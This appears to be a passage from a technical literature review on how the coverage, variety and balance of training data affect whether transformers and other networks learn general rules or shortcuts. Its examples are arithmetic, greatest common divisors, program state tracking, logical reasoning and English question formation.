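Zhou and colleagues' experiment with balanced carry lengths also supports adding rare cases. But they found that a transformer can handle long carries without them if it writes the answer in reverse, starting with the units. After training on ordinary random sums, their reversed model handled carries longer than any in training, while the model that wrote the first digit first did not. They credit Lee and colleagues (2023) with observing that the reverse order is easier. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a smaller difference between the two orders. Its models trained on sums of up to 10 digits and then on their own answers to longer ones. They had never seen a carry through 20 digits, but solved such sums almost perfectly in reverse order and 80% of the time in the usual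 order.

The order matters because a model that writes the leftmost digit first must work out in one step whether a carry will arrive from any column to the right. In reverse order, it needs only the current column, the previous column and the digit it has just written, and random sums contain every combination of these many times. Long chains of carries are therefore made up of steps the model has trained on, even when the whole sums are new. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), models that trained on random numbers from 0 to 999 and wrote their answers in reverse remained generally accurate on sums with the largest possible carry in every column, though accuracy fell as the number of addends rose from two to four.

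Long chains of carries don't explain every failure on long sums. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that almost all errors on 20-digit sums occurred when there were at least two carries in a row. But about 98% of random 20-digit sums contain two carries in a row, so that result alone is weak evidence that carries caused the errors. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) found no significant difference between errors with and without a carry. On sums longer than those in training, a model may fail to keep track of digit positions.

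### Divisors that depend on the choice of numbers

Transformers trained on random data learned a clear heuristic for the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both of two given numbers. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained them on random pairs of numbers up to a million. With numbers written in base 10, the model got 84.7% of new random pairs right, but when Charton tested each divisor from 1 to 100 separately, it recognized only 13.

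All 13 divisors were products of 2s and 5s, so a model can detect divisibility by them from the last digits of a number in base 10. For any pair, the model gave the largest divisor on this list that divides both numbers. It answered 5 when the correct answer was 15, and 1 when the correct answer was 7. The heuristic scores well because small divisors are common. The greatest common divisor of two random numbers is 1 in 61% of cases, so a model that always answered 1 would get 61% right.

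Charton then changed how often different numbers occurred in training but kept the tests the same. With uniform sampling, 90% of the numbers are above 100,000. Log-uniform sampling makes one-digit numbers about as common as six-digit ones. A further change made large divisors more common as answers. These changes gave the best results in base 10.

| Training pairs | Divisors recognized, out of 100 | Accuracy on random pairs |
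|---|---|---|
| Uniform numbers | 13 | 84.7% |
| Log-uniform numbers | 48 | 97.6% |
| Log-uniform numbers and answers | 65 | 94.3% |

After the last change, the model recognized 17 more divisors even though its accuracy on random pairs fell, so accuracy alone would have been misleading. With larger bases, the same two changes brought the total to 91.

But the models still chose the largest suitable divisor from a list and hadn't learned Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, which works for any pair of numbers. The new training data added small primes such as 3 and 7, and their multiples, to the list, but large primes were still missing.

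When all the answers from 1 to 100 were equally common in the training data, base-10 accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% within 300,000 training examples. The model still sorted the pairs into the same groups, but the training data no longer favored one answer within a group. At one point, the model answered 1 for all pairs whose greatest common divisor was 1, 3, 7 or 9, and soon afterwards it answered 73 for all of them. With the natural distribution, the smallest answer in each group is also the most common, so the imbalance had led the model to the right one. With longer training in base 1,000, the model eventually predicted 95 divisors correctly, but it was then least accurate on 1, 2 and 3.

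### Repeating a smaller sample

More distinct examples can also make learning slower. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), Charton and Kempe kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how many examples were distinct. For greatest common divisors, they trained each model on about a billion examples, counting repeats. Models that saw 25 million different number pairs about 42 times each learned 62 divisors on average, while models that almost never saw the same pair twice learned 27. Too much repetition also hurt, as models with only a million different pairs stopped improving at 21 divisors.

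The difference was larger for multiplication modulo 67 with numbers up to a million. These are the results after 600 million training examples.

| Different examples | Models with at least 99% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 0 of 30 |

Repeating only a small part of the data also helped. Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed random set of 50,000 pairs and generated the rest afresh. The models learned 67 divisors on average, compared with 25 when all examples were fresh. Choosing the repeated pairs more carefully helped little or not at all, so the benefit came from repetition itself.

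These results count against the idea that more variety always makes a model more likely to learn the rule. They don't mean that narrow data are better, because the smaller sets were still random samples of the whole grid, with no region left out. Even a billion pairs would cover only 0.1% of the grid.

### When rare cases become too common

Making rare cases more common can also prevent learning. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied a function based on the Collatz sequence. The function takes an odd number *n* and repeatedly replaces it with (3*n* + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves it until the result is odd. For example, 7 becomes 11, 17, 26 and finally 13, which takes three steps up and one step down. Half of all odd numbers need one step up, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and so on. The steps down follow the same pattern.

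The models trained on about 300 million random numbers up to a trillion, and the best reached 99.7% accuracy. They learned combinations of up and down steps one at a time, starting with the most common. Accuracy was above 95% on the combinations a model had learned and below 1% on the rest. The models didn't learn a general way to decide how often to repeat the arithmetic. When a number needed more steps than a model had learned, the model usually did the right arithmetic but stopped too early. In base 27, for instance, most wrong answers were exactly two, four or eight times the correct one, because the model hadn't halved often enough.

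Charton and Narayanan made every number of upward steps from 1 to 16 equally common in training to provide more of the rare cases, but kept the natural distribution for the test numbers. Accuracy rose from 99.7% to 100% in base 24 but fell from 99.8% to 93.9% in base 32. It dropped to about 1% or less in every odd base, including base 33, where it had been 89%.

Charton and Narayanan suggest that models using odd bases need the natural distribution to start learning. The easiest combination, one step up and one down, made up 25% of the original training data but only about 3% of the rebalanced data. That may be too few examples to learn from, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the odd-base models also failed under a milder rebalancing that left this combination at about 15%.

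## Program execution and state tracking

A program's state is the values of all its variables, and a computer runs the program by updating that state one instruction at a time. In this invented example, three variables each hold one digit. Every instruction adds one variable to another and keeps only the last digit of the sum.

| Instruction | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| a = a + b | 2 | 5 | 2 |
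| c = c + a | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| b = b + c | 2 | 9 | 4 |

Programs are useful for studying training data coverage because researchers can choose the instructions and decide whether the data show the program's intermediate states. Programmers call a record of these states an execution trace.

### Covering instructions instead of states

Ten variables that each hold one digit have ten billion possible states, but the result of adding one variable to another depends only on their two digits. There are 90 ordered pairs of variables and 100 pairs of digits, so 9,000 examples cover every possible step in a program of any length. A learner can generalize from these examples only if it ignores the other eight variables. The small number of distinct steps would not reduce the number of examples RPNI needs, because its characteristic samples grow with the number of states.

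*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that a neural network can learn to execute an algorithm exactly from far fewer training examples than there are possible inputs. The proof covers two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, where a known formula describes the predictions after training. Each training example shows one local step, such as adding the two bits in a column or passing on a carry, and leaves the rest of the input blank. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 examples, although there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) possible inputs. To solve a sum, the network updates all the columns at once, and a simple procedure rounds its output to 0s and 1s and feeds it back in. The sum is complete after at most 20 rounds.

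The proof works because each output bit is a weighted sum over the training examples. Examples that match part of the input have positive weight, and the others have zero or slightly negative weight. A bit that should be 1 is correct if few of the non-matching examples also set it to 1. For addition, the bit is correct with up to three such examples, and there is never more than one. Averaging the outputs of many networks then removes the random differences between them.

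The same proof covers multiplication and an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative", which is enough on its own to write any program. But the proof assumes that the training data present each instruction separately, in a code that keeps different examples from overlapping, and adding memory requires retraining. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which uses similar theory, reports that performance falls as instructions collide more often. These results show that covering the instructions can be enough, but they do not show that a network will discover the instructions in ordinary sequences.

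### Random programs for a grid robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model on programs that steer a robot called Karel around an 8 × 8 grid. The programs use five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They sampled 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions, without loops or conditions. Each training sequence shows five random starting grids and the grids that the program turns them into, followed by the program itself, but leaves out the intermediate grids. About 12.2 million programs of these lengths exist, so the training data contain at most about 4% of them.

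After training, the model received new pairs of grids and had to write a program for each pair that turns the first grid into the second. It succeeded 92.4% of the time. Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's activations after each instruction it wrote. The probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. During the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose along with the share of correct programs.

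The probes might have computed the program states themselves. The activations could contain just the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and a probe could learn to execute that list. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings. A mild version swapped the meanings of the two turns, while a drastic one changed all five instructions, so that "turn right", for instance, moved the robot forward. They ran the model's programs again under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the resulting states from the old activations. If the activations held only the starting grids and the instructions, the new meanings should have been as easy for the probes to learn as the original ones.

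| Probe | Original meanings | Turns swapped | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| 1-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 2-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe was less accurate under the new meanings, so the activations contain some information about what the instructions do. But the largest probe reached 76% on meanings the model had never encountered, so its 82% on the original meanings is weak evidence by itself that the model knows them. The evidence for the model's own knowledge is the difference in accuracy between the original and new meanings, which ranges from 2 to 12 percentage points.

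Jin and Rinard also conclude that the activations anticipate states the program has not yet reached, but their evidence for this is weak. Two instructions ahead, the largest probe was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for repeating the true current state. One instruction ahead, the probe did worse than this baseline, at 79.2% against 83.9%. They didn't train a model on a narrower set of programs, so the study shows that training on random programs can lead a model to represent states, but not that the randomness was necessary.

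### Counting instead of tracking

A transformer has far fewer layers than a long program has steps, so it can't use one layer for each step. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) investigated what it does instead by training transformers to output the state of an automaton after every symbol of a random 100-symbol sequence. For every finite automaton they tried, the best of 20 training runs had more than 99% accuracy on new random sequences.

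Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps. A shortcut can be exact, so it isn't necessarily a heuristic. They prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, but a trained model may not learn an exact one.

Parity is the simplest case. The state is a single bit that flips at every 1 and stays the same at every 0. Starting from 0, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 produces the states 1, 1, 0, 1. A transformer can compute the final state in a single layer without tracking these changes. Attention adds up the 1s to get 3, and the feedforward network that follows maps 3 to odd. The model has to learn this mapping separately for each count, so it may fail on counts that were rare in training.

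In 99.8% of random 100-symbol sequences, the number of 1s is between 35 and 65. Only about one in 1.8 billion has at least eighty, and Liu and colleagues trained on at most a million sequences. As the counting explanation predicts, accuracy fell when they made 1s rarer or more common than in training, and it was poor for unfamiliar counts. It also fell sharply on longer sequences. Randomly shifting the position labels during training, so that the model saw every label used in the test, reduced this drop but didn't eliminate it.

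The training data was complete by the usual measures of coverage. The parity automaton has two states and two symbols, so it has only four transitions, and the data could include each of them up to 25 million times. But the data didn't cover the full range of the number of 1s, which the model's solution depends on even though the automaton doesn't need it. One therefore can't predict whether a model will generalise from the states and transitions in its training data without also knowing what the model computes.

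A recurrent network made no errors in either test. Liu and colleagues' transformer also made no errors after they trained it to write down each state before reading the next symbol and to attend mainly to recent items. The model could then apply the four transitions one at a time, all of which are common in random data.

### Two ways to follow a shuffle

Counting symbols is enough to compute parity, but not to track objects that keep changing places, because the result depends on the order of the symbols. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on sequences of 100 random rearrangements of three or five objects. The model had to give the objects' current order after each rearrangement.

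Researchers found two mechanisms for tracking the order of objects through a sequence of rearrangements. In the pairing mechanism, each layer combines neighbouring stretches of the sequence into a single rearrangement. The stretches double in length from layer to layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. The parity mechanism begins with an easier calculation. Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps, and the number of swaps needed is either always odd or always even. The early layers add up the rearrangements that need an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, or 60 of 120 for five objects. Later layers choose among the rest in a way that resembles the pairing mechanism.

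To distinguish the mechanisms, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then copied activations from the original run into the new one, layer by layer, to see which restored the original answer. Every group of models produced results that matched one of the two patterns, and probes for the order and the parity were consistent with those results. Li and colleagues caution that a matching pattern is necessary for a mechanism but doesn't prove it, because the real computation is probably messier.

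Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. Models with the pairing mechanism usually handled longer sequences than models with the parity mechanism. The latter still got the parity right, which was the easier part of their solution, at lengths where they no longer got the order right.

The training sequences were equally random in both cases, and changing only their order could change which mechanism a model learned. The type of model and its starting weights had the most influence, while its size had little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the pairing and parity mechanisms. Pythia models tended to learn the pairing mechanism if they had been pretrained on ordinary text and the parity mechanism if they were trained from scratch.

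Li and colleagues could also influence which mechanism a model learned by training it on a different task first. Models first trained to predict only the parity learned the parity mechanism, even when they were pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the pairing mechanism. Models first trained on next-item prediction, using artificial documents in which certain rearrangements tended to occur together, always learned the pairing mechanism. Documents of completely random rearrangements made no difference. The amount of coverage in the main task therefore didn't determine how the model solved it.

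### How many rewriting rules are enough

The experiments above fix the instructions and vary the sequences. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) tests whether a model can carry out instructions it has never seen. Each input gives a rewriting rule and a string of letters, and the model must apply the rule to the leftmost match. For example, the rule "ca becomes t" turns "bcacab" into "btcab". Chains of such rewrites can perform any computation.

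In one experiment, small GPT-2 models were each trained on a million examples, with the number of distinct rules varied. No model trained on fewer than 300 rules could apply new ones, even though each training rule came with more than 3,000 examples. Every model trained on 1,000 or more rules could, even when each rule had only a handful of examples. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules and resembles the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for regression.

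The kind of rules in the training data mattered as well as their number. In one test, all the training rules involved highly regular patterns, either repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated blocks or mirror images. Models trained on only one of these kinds scored zero on less regular patterns, however many rules they had seen. Training on both repeated letters and repeated blocks didn't help, but models trained on all three kinds could apply rules with unrestricted patterns.

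Variety in the strings could partly make up for a lack of rules. The next table shows accuracy on new rules when the pattern occurred between 1 and 20 times in the test strings.

| Times the pattern occurs in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

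When a few rules accounted for most of the examples, models trained on 1,000 rules did much worse, while those trained on 10,000 or more were barely affected. An uneven distribution has much the same effect as removing rules, so it only does harm when there are few rules to begin with.

### Two samplers of one logic problem

These results favour broad random data, but they don't show that any broad random sample is enough. The strongest evidence that some are not comes from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). The task in each problem is to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. For example, "Alice is smart" and "if smart, evil" prove that Alice is evil. The problems have 5 to 30 properties and up to 120 rules, and need at most six steps of reasoning.

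Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, which read each whole problem at once and answered true or false. The model was large enough for the task, because they could set its weights by hand to solve every problem of up to ten steps.

The problems came from two samplers. The rules-first sampler picks facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. The answers-first sampler decides at random which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either can produce every possible problem. Each supplied 560,000 problems, split between training and testing, with equal numbers at each reasoning depth, measured in steps. The table gives accuracy by depth.

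| Training sampler | Test sampler | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
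| Both | Answers first, more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

A model that had learned to reason would do equally well in every row. Training on data from both samplers seemed to solve the problem, but slightly changing one of the samplers lowered accuracy on six-step problems to 55%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical cues. With more rules, a statement has more ways to be true, so the number of rules helps predict the answer. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" in 50% of problems with 38 rules but in 93% of those with 80. The exact relation depends on the sampler, so a model that relies on it will make errors on other data. When they balanced true and false answers for each number of rules up to 80, accuracy on six-step problems from the answers-first sampler rose from 57% to 68%.

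Removing every cue by balancing the answers isn't practical. For problems with 15 facts, it requires generating at least 5.5 times as many problems as are kept. The factor rises to 20 for problems that also share a narrow range of average rule lengths, and to 56 when the number of rules is fixed as well. Sampling uniformly from all possible problems doesn't help either, since more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 properties and 120 rules.

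The objection shows that a random sampler can fail to teach the rule even if it can produce every case. It is weaker against the idea that coverage matters, because such a sampler still leaves out most cases in practice, as with random games. The failure was also only partial. The rules-first model solved 96% of the other sampler's three-step problems, so it had learned something that carried over to short proofs. The training data gave only the final answers, not the proof steps.

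### Training on every step

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) shows how far a model can generalise when the training data include the steps of the computation. The network reads one cell of a grid at a time, writes a symbol there and moves to another cell. It is trained on traces from an expert program, which record what the expert read and did at each step but not its internal state. In the main experiment, the expert is an interpreter that carries out any program written on the grid. The interpreter has 15 internal states and nine symbols, so at most 135 combinations of state and symbol determine everything it does.

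Papazov and colleagues trained a network with 4,335 weights on 75 traces from five programs, with inputs of up to five symbols. It then executed those programs and five new ones without error in every test, on inputs of up to 500 symbols. The longest test of the trained networks took 15.3 million steps. The researchers also extracted finite automata from trained networks and proved that these automata run every program correctly on every input. Extending the proof to the networks themselves requires an assumption about the stability of their activations, which the tests supported.

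Even these traces don't determine the rule. For binary addition and multiplication, Papazov and colleagues constructed false solutions that match the expert on every input up to the training length but stop too early on longer ones, so training on every short input can't rule them out. Yet for each task, five of the six network configurations large enough to represent the false solutions passed tests on inputs hundreds of times longer than those in training. A bias toward simpler solutions could explain this, because the false solutions need more states than the correct ones (14 instead of 11 for addition, and 38 instead of 32 for multiplication). Papazov and colleagues leave the cause open, and some of their other training schedules failed.

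States can also be useful training targets when the data come from an expert. In *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) trained models on plans from a classical planning program. The models predicted the next state instead of the next action, and a search then chose the legal action whose result was closest to that prediction. After training on nine problems with few blocks, the best of these models solved 50% of larger block-stacking problems, compared with 13% for the best transformer that predicted actions. Predicting states also worked better for visiting every location on a map (100% against 64%), but worse for moving balls with a gripper (42% against 79%), and neither approach solved any of the larger delivery problems. The gains depended on describing the state in a way that works for any number of objects. With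 a fixed slot for each object, the models that predicted states rarely solved larger problems.

Developers have also applied the idea to ordinary code. *CWM* (2025) presents the Code World Model, a language model trained on traces that list the variables' current values at each executed line. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), the model has 32 billion weights and was trained on traces from more than 120 million functions.

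Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, tested the model on short programs that apply five functions in a row. It was right every time for numbers, lists and five other data types, though with only ten programs per type. For strings, it was right 25% of the time. Its average accuracy on single calls to these string functions was 95%, so if errors were independent, it would have got about 79% of the five-step programs right.

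Rahmani's explanation is that the model reads chunks of text rather than individual characters, and the same characters can fall into different chunks depending on their neighbours. For example, the separator "-." is a single chunk on its own, but "a-.-.b" is split into chunks that don't include it, so the model failed to find the separator there. An operation that is one simple case for a programmer is therefore many different cases for the model, and training has to cover them separately or teach the model how they are related.

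In another test, the model had to follow up to 128 commands that rearranged the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it lost its place in the program and wrote down the wrong command, not because it applied a command incorrectly. When Rahmani supplied the right command at each step, the model reached the correct final state 90% of the time after 128 steps, or less than one error per thousand updates.

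## Grammar: which sentences make a model learn tree-based rules

English speakers turn "The cat does bite" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. If a sentence has two auxiliaries, the one that moves depends on how the words group into phrases, which linguists draw as a tree. In 1971 Noam Chomsky argued that children choose the right auxiliary even though they hear few sentences that could teach them to. Researchers now train neural networks on the same problem because they can control exactly which kinds of sentences the training data contain.

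### Two tasks with two rules each

Both rules can turn "The cat that doesn't purr does bite" into a question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary to the front, which gives "Doesn't the cat that purr does bite?" The tree-based rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Since "that doesn't purr" is a smaller clause attached to "cat", the main clause is "the cat does bite", and the question is "Does the cat that doesn't purr bite?"

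The other task is to put a past-tense sentence, such as "The key to the boxes vanished", into the present tense. The model has to choose a singular or plural verb. The tree-based rule makes the verb agree with the subject, "key", and gives "vanishes". The linear rule uses the nearest noun before the verb, "boxes", so it gives "vanish". The linear rules in both tasks are heuristics.

In each task, the tree-based and linear rules give the same answer on every training example, such as turning "The cat does chase the dogs that do bark" into a question or putting "The key to the box vanished" into the present tense, so a model can get new examples of this kind right with either rule. On test examples where the rules disagree, the tree-based rule scores 100% and the linear rule 0%, so a model's score on these shows which rule it learned.

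The standard dataset for questions has 100,000 examples. In half of them the model turns a sentence into a question, and in the other half it repeats the sentence. The sentences to repeat include ones like the one about the cat that doesn't purr, but the model never sees such a sentence turned into a question, so the test falls in a combination gap. Researchers usually score only the first word of the question, which is "do", "does", "don't" or "doesn't", so guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

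### Early stopping and the training objective

In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained small three-layer transformers on both tasks. On questions, the median accuracy over ten seeds was 0.03%, and the models overwhelmingly gave the linear rule's answer. Some recurrent networks did better, and the best type had a median of 33%. The transformers also failed to follow the tree-based rule when inflecting verbs, placing "not" in a sentence, and working out whom "himself" refers to. Petty and Frank concluded that the grammatical ability of large language models comes mainly from their training data rather than from the transformer design.

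Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attributed such failures to ending training too early. Earlier studies had stopped once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stopped improving. At that point, Murty and colleagues' models averaged less than 40% on the test questions and less than 50% on verbs. After 300,000 training steps, the averages were roughly 90% and 80%. The delay resembles the one in arithmetic, but there the model gives up memorised answers, while here it switches between two procedures that both work on new examples of the familiar kinds. Models of intermediate depth made the switch in most runs, but the shallowest and deepest models, with 2 and 10 layers, did so in few or none.

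The two studies also used different training objectives. Petty and Frank penalised errors only in the output sentence, whereas Murty and colleagues also penalised errors in the input sentence, as in ordinary language modelling. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks, with five seeds each. Only language modelling consistently gave high scores, averaging about 75% on English questions and verbs. The other objectives had as many training steps, so early stopping can't explain all of the earlier failures.

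A likely reason is that the objective changes what the model learns from the copies. If the loss covers only the output, the model can repeat the sentence word by word without analysing it. When the loss also covers the input, the model has to predict whether "do" or "does" follows "The cat that doesn't purr", which depends on the subject. But including the input isn't always necessary, since 12-layer models trained with an output-only loss learned to form questions perfectly on three of five random seeds.

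Ahuja and colleagues also found both rules inside a single model by switching off some of its attention heads. After 15,000 steps, the full model got 30% of the test questions right. With one selection of heads it got 100%, and with another it got 0% while still handling all the familiar sentences. Both selections could still be found at the end of training. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that contradict the linear rule, they could no longer find a selection that followed it.

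### Which grammar explains the data more compactly

To explain why language modelling favours the tree-based rule, Ahuja and colleagues compared four grammars on a simplified agreement task. They scored each grammar higher if it was simpler and if it made the training data more probable. The same trade-off between fit and complexity accounts for memorisation in regression. The data consist of sentence types, which are sequences of word categories such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The table gives the logarithms of the scores, so the number closest to zero is the best.

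| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-based agreement | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear agreement | −1,235 | −220 |
| A list of all the sentence types | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any word category in any order | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better than the tree-based one, but it needs 63 production rules instead of 38. With 12 types, the grammar that allows any order scores best because it is so short. The results for transformers trained on 50,000 sentences from each set matched these comparisons. Those trained on 120 types chose the right main verb almost every time on the test sentences, while those trained on 12 types were right about half the time, which means they had no preference for either rule.

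Ahuja and colleagues present this match as a correlation, and it rests on two datasets. Only the larger dataset contains relative clauses, such as "that doesn't purr", so the comparison can't show whether the number of sentence types or the kind of sentence made the difference.

### Sentences with a clause in the middle

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) separated these two factors in *Sometimes I am a Tree* by changing the training sentences while keeping the model and the language-modelling objective fixed. They trained models with 50 random seeds in each main condition.

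In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The cat that doesn't purr does bite". In a right-branching sentence, the clause comes at the end, as in "The cat does chase the dogs that do bark". In the question task, only the copies can be centre-embedded, because turning a centre-embedded sentence into a question would reveal which rule is correct.

No model trained without centre-embedded copies learned the tree-based rule with any of the 50 seeds, whether the other half of the data consisted of right-branching copies or was left out. When all the copies were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the tree-based rule. All the models got 100% on familiar kinds of question. Qin and colleagues argue that a model can predict the verb in a right-branching sentence from the neighbouring words, because it comes right after its subject. In a centre-embedded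 sentence, a clause of varying length separates the two, so they argue that it is more efficient for the model to represent the sentence's structure.

The copies therefore affect how the model forms questions even though they contain no questions. Similarly, the chess models learned much about answering checks from games without any checks.

Replacing just 1% of the centre-embedded copies with right-branching ones made the models considerably less likely to learn the tree-based rule. With 99% right-branching copies, the models consistently scored 0%, so they had learned the linear rule. When Qin and colleagues removed the remaining centre-embedded copies, the score rose to about 25%, which is what guessing gives, so the models had learned neither rule for centre-embedded sentences.

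For verbs, the task itself can include centre-embedded sentences, as long as the subject and the nearby noun are both singular or both plural. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most seeds did worse than chance on test sentences like "The key to the boxes vanished". At 50%, most seeds succeeded on both these and sentences with an embedded clause.

The evidence from verbs is weaker in one respect, because a model can get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun in the sentence, as Ahuja and colleagues point out. They ruled this out for their own models by checking all the verbs, but Qin and colleagues scored only the main verb.

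### Stable and unstable runs

Qin and colleagues tested five mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching copies, measuring how much test accuracy changed over each 2,000 training steps. Every stable run of the question task ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy. With some mixtures, stable runs ended at both extremes, depending on the seed. In unstable runs, accuracy swung widely during training and often ended somewhere in between. Training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences, however, were stable and nearly the same for all seeds.

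Averaging accuracy over seeds can therefore be misleading. An average of 75% could come from three models that follow the tree-based rule and one that follows the linear rule, even though none of them is right 75% of the time.

These results also help to explain the late switch. On the original dataset, which mixes both kinds of copies, accuracy fell to 0% in every run at about the time the training penalty levelled off, and only then began to rise. Qin and colleagues argue that the two kinds favour different rules, and that this competition makes training unstable and allows a late change. When one kind dominates, the model learns the rule it favours without a gradual transition.

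### Variety and the kind of sentence

The next experiment varied the number of distinct syntax trees in the training set while keeping its size fixed at 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded copies. Two sentences have the same tree if they differ only in their words, like "The cat sees a dog" and "A girl eats the cake".

| Distinct trees among the copies | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but no general rule |
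| 5 to 20 | Unstable training |
| 50 or more | Tree-based rule learned reliably |

A model trained on copied sentences that all had the same tree structure applied the tree-based rule to test sentences with that structure or a similar one. On the least similar sentences, its accuracy was about 25%, no better than guessing.

Qin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 99% right-branching copies, varying the trees only among the other 1%, about 500 centre-embedded sentences. The same three stages appeared, but this time the models with the most varied data settled on the linear rule, so greater variety among these sentences made the models apply the wrong rule more consistently.

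The variety of training sentences therefore determines whether a model learns a general procedure, and the most common kind of sentence determines which one it learns. Varied data can also teach a heuristic that the model applies everywhere, so it is too simple to say that broad data give rules and narrow data give heuristics. Counting distinct trees, like counting visited states, doesn't show whether the data favour the right rule.

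### Finding the automaton inside a network

Test sentences that distinguish between two known rules can't reveal a third rule that nobody has thought of. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained recurrent networks to classify strings as valid or invalid, then reconstructed the automaton each network had learned. Their method doesn't require a list of candidate rules.

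Weiss and colleagues used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. RPNI works from a fixed sample, whereas L\* chooses which strings to test. The network classifies each string, and L\* builds an automaton from the answers. L\* then needs either confirmation that the automaton is correct or a counterexample. To find counterexamples, Weiss and colleagues built a second, rough automaton by grouping the network's internal states. When the two automata classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on it. The result either corrected the L\* automaton or showed that a group of states needed splitting.

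For 36 of 54 networks trained on small random automata, this process recovered exactly the right automaton. Other networks had perfect scores but had not learned the correct rule. One network, trained to recognize balanced brackets, classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The first counterexamples showed that it could handle increasingly deep nesting, but the search then found an unbalanced string that it accepted. Testing up to 1,000 random strings of each length found no such error.

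Another network was trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The same generator produced the training and test strings, and it made invalid addresses by altering valid ones, so the test covered only the kinds of error that the generator commonly made.

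### Learning formal languages from samples

Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, compared neural networks with RPNI and L\*, algorithms that construct automata. They used small controllers, such as one that decides which of several users gets access to a shared resource, and generated training sequences by random walks through each controller's states. The neural networks reproduced 33.3% of the controllers perfectly, compared with 56.0% for RPNI and 77.3% for L\*.

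The comparison somewhat favors RPNI, which could use up to 30,000 sequences, while each network had 9,000 and had to match every output exactly. The networks were also a simple type that adds each input's effect to the current state, although in a controller an input's effect usually depends on the state. Still, RPNI's results show that random walks often contained enough information to reproduce a controller perfectly, so a network's failure doesn't by itself show that its training data were inadequate.

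It is also hard to tell how many examples of a state a network needs. Generating many datasets and checking whether models do better on states that occur more often can give the wrong answer, as Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) show in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*. They developed a way to sample strings from an automaton so that a chosen state, symbol or transition occurs an exact number of times in the whole dataset. With random automata of 50 states, the error on a symbol fell as they added occurrences of it. But when they only counted occurrences in ordinary samples, the error at first rose with the count, up to about 250 occurrences, because the automata that rarely produce a given symbol were easier to learn.

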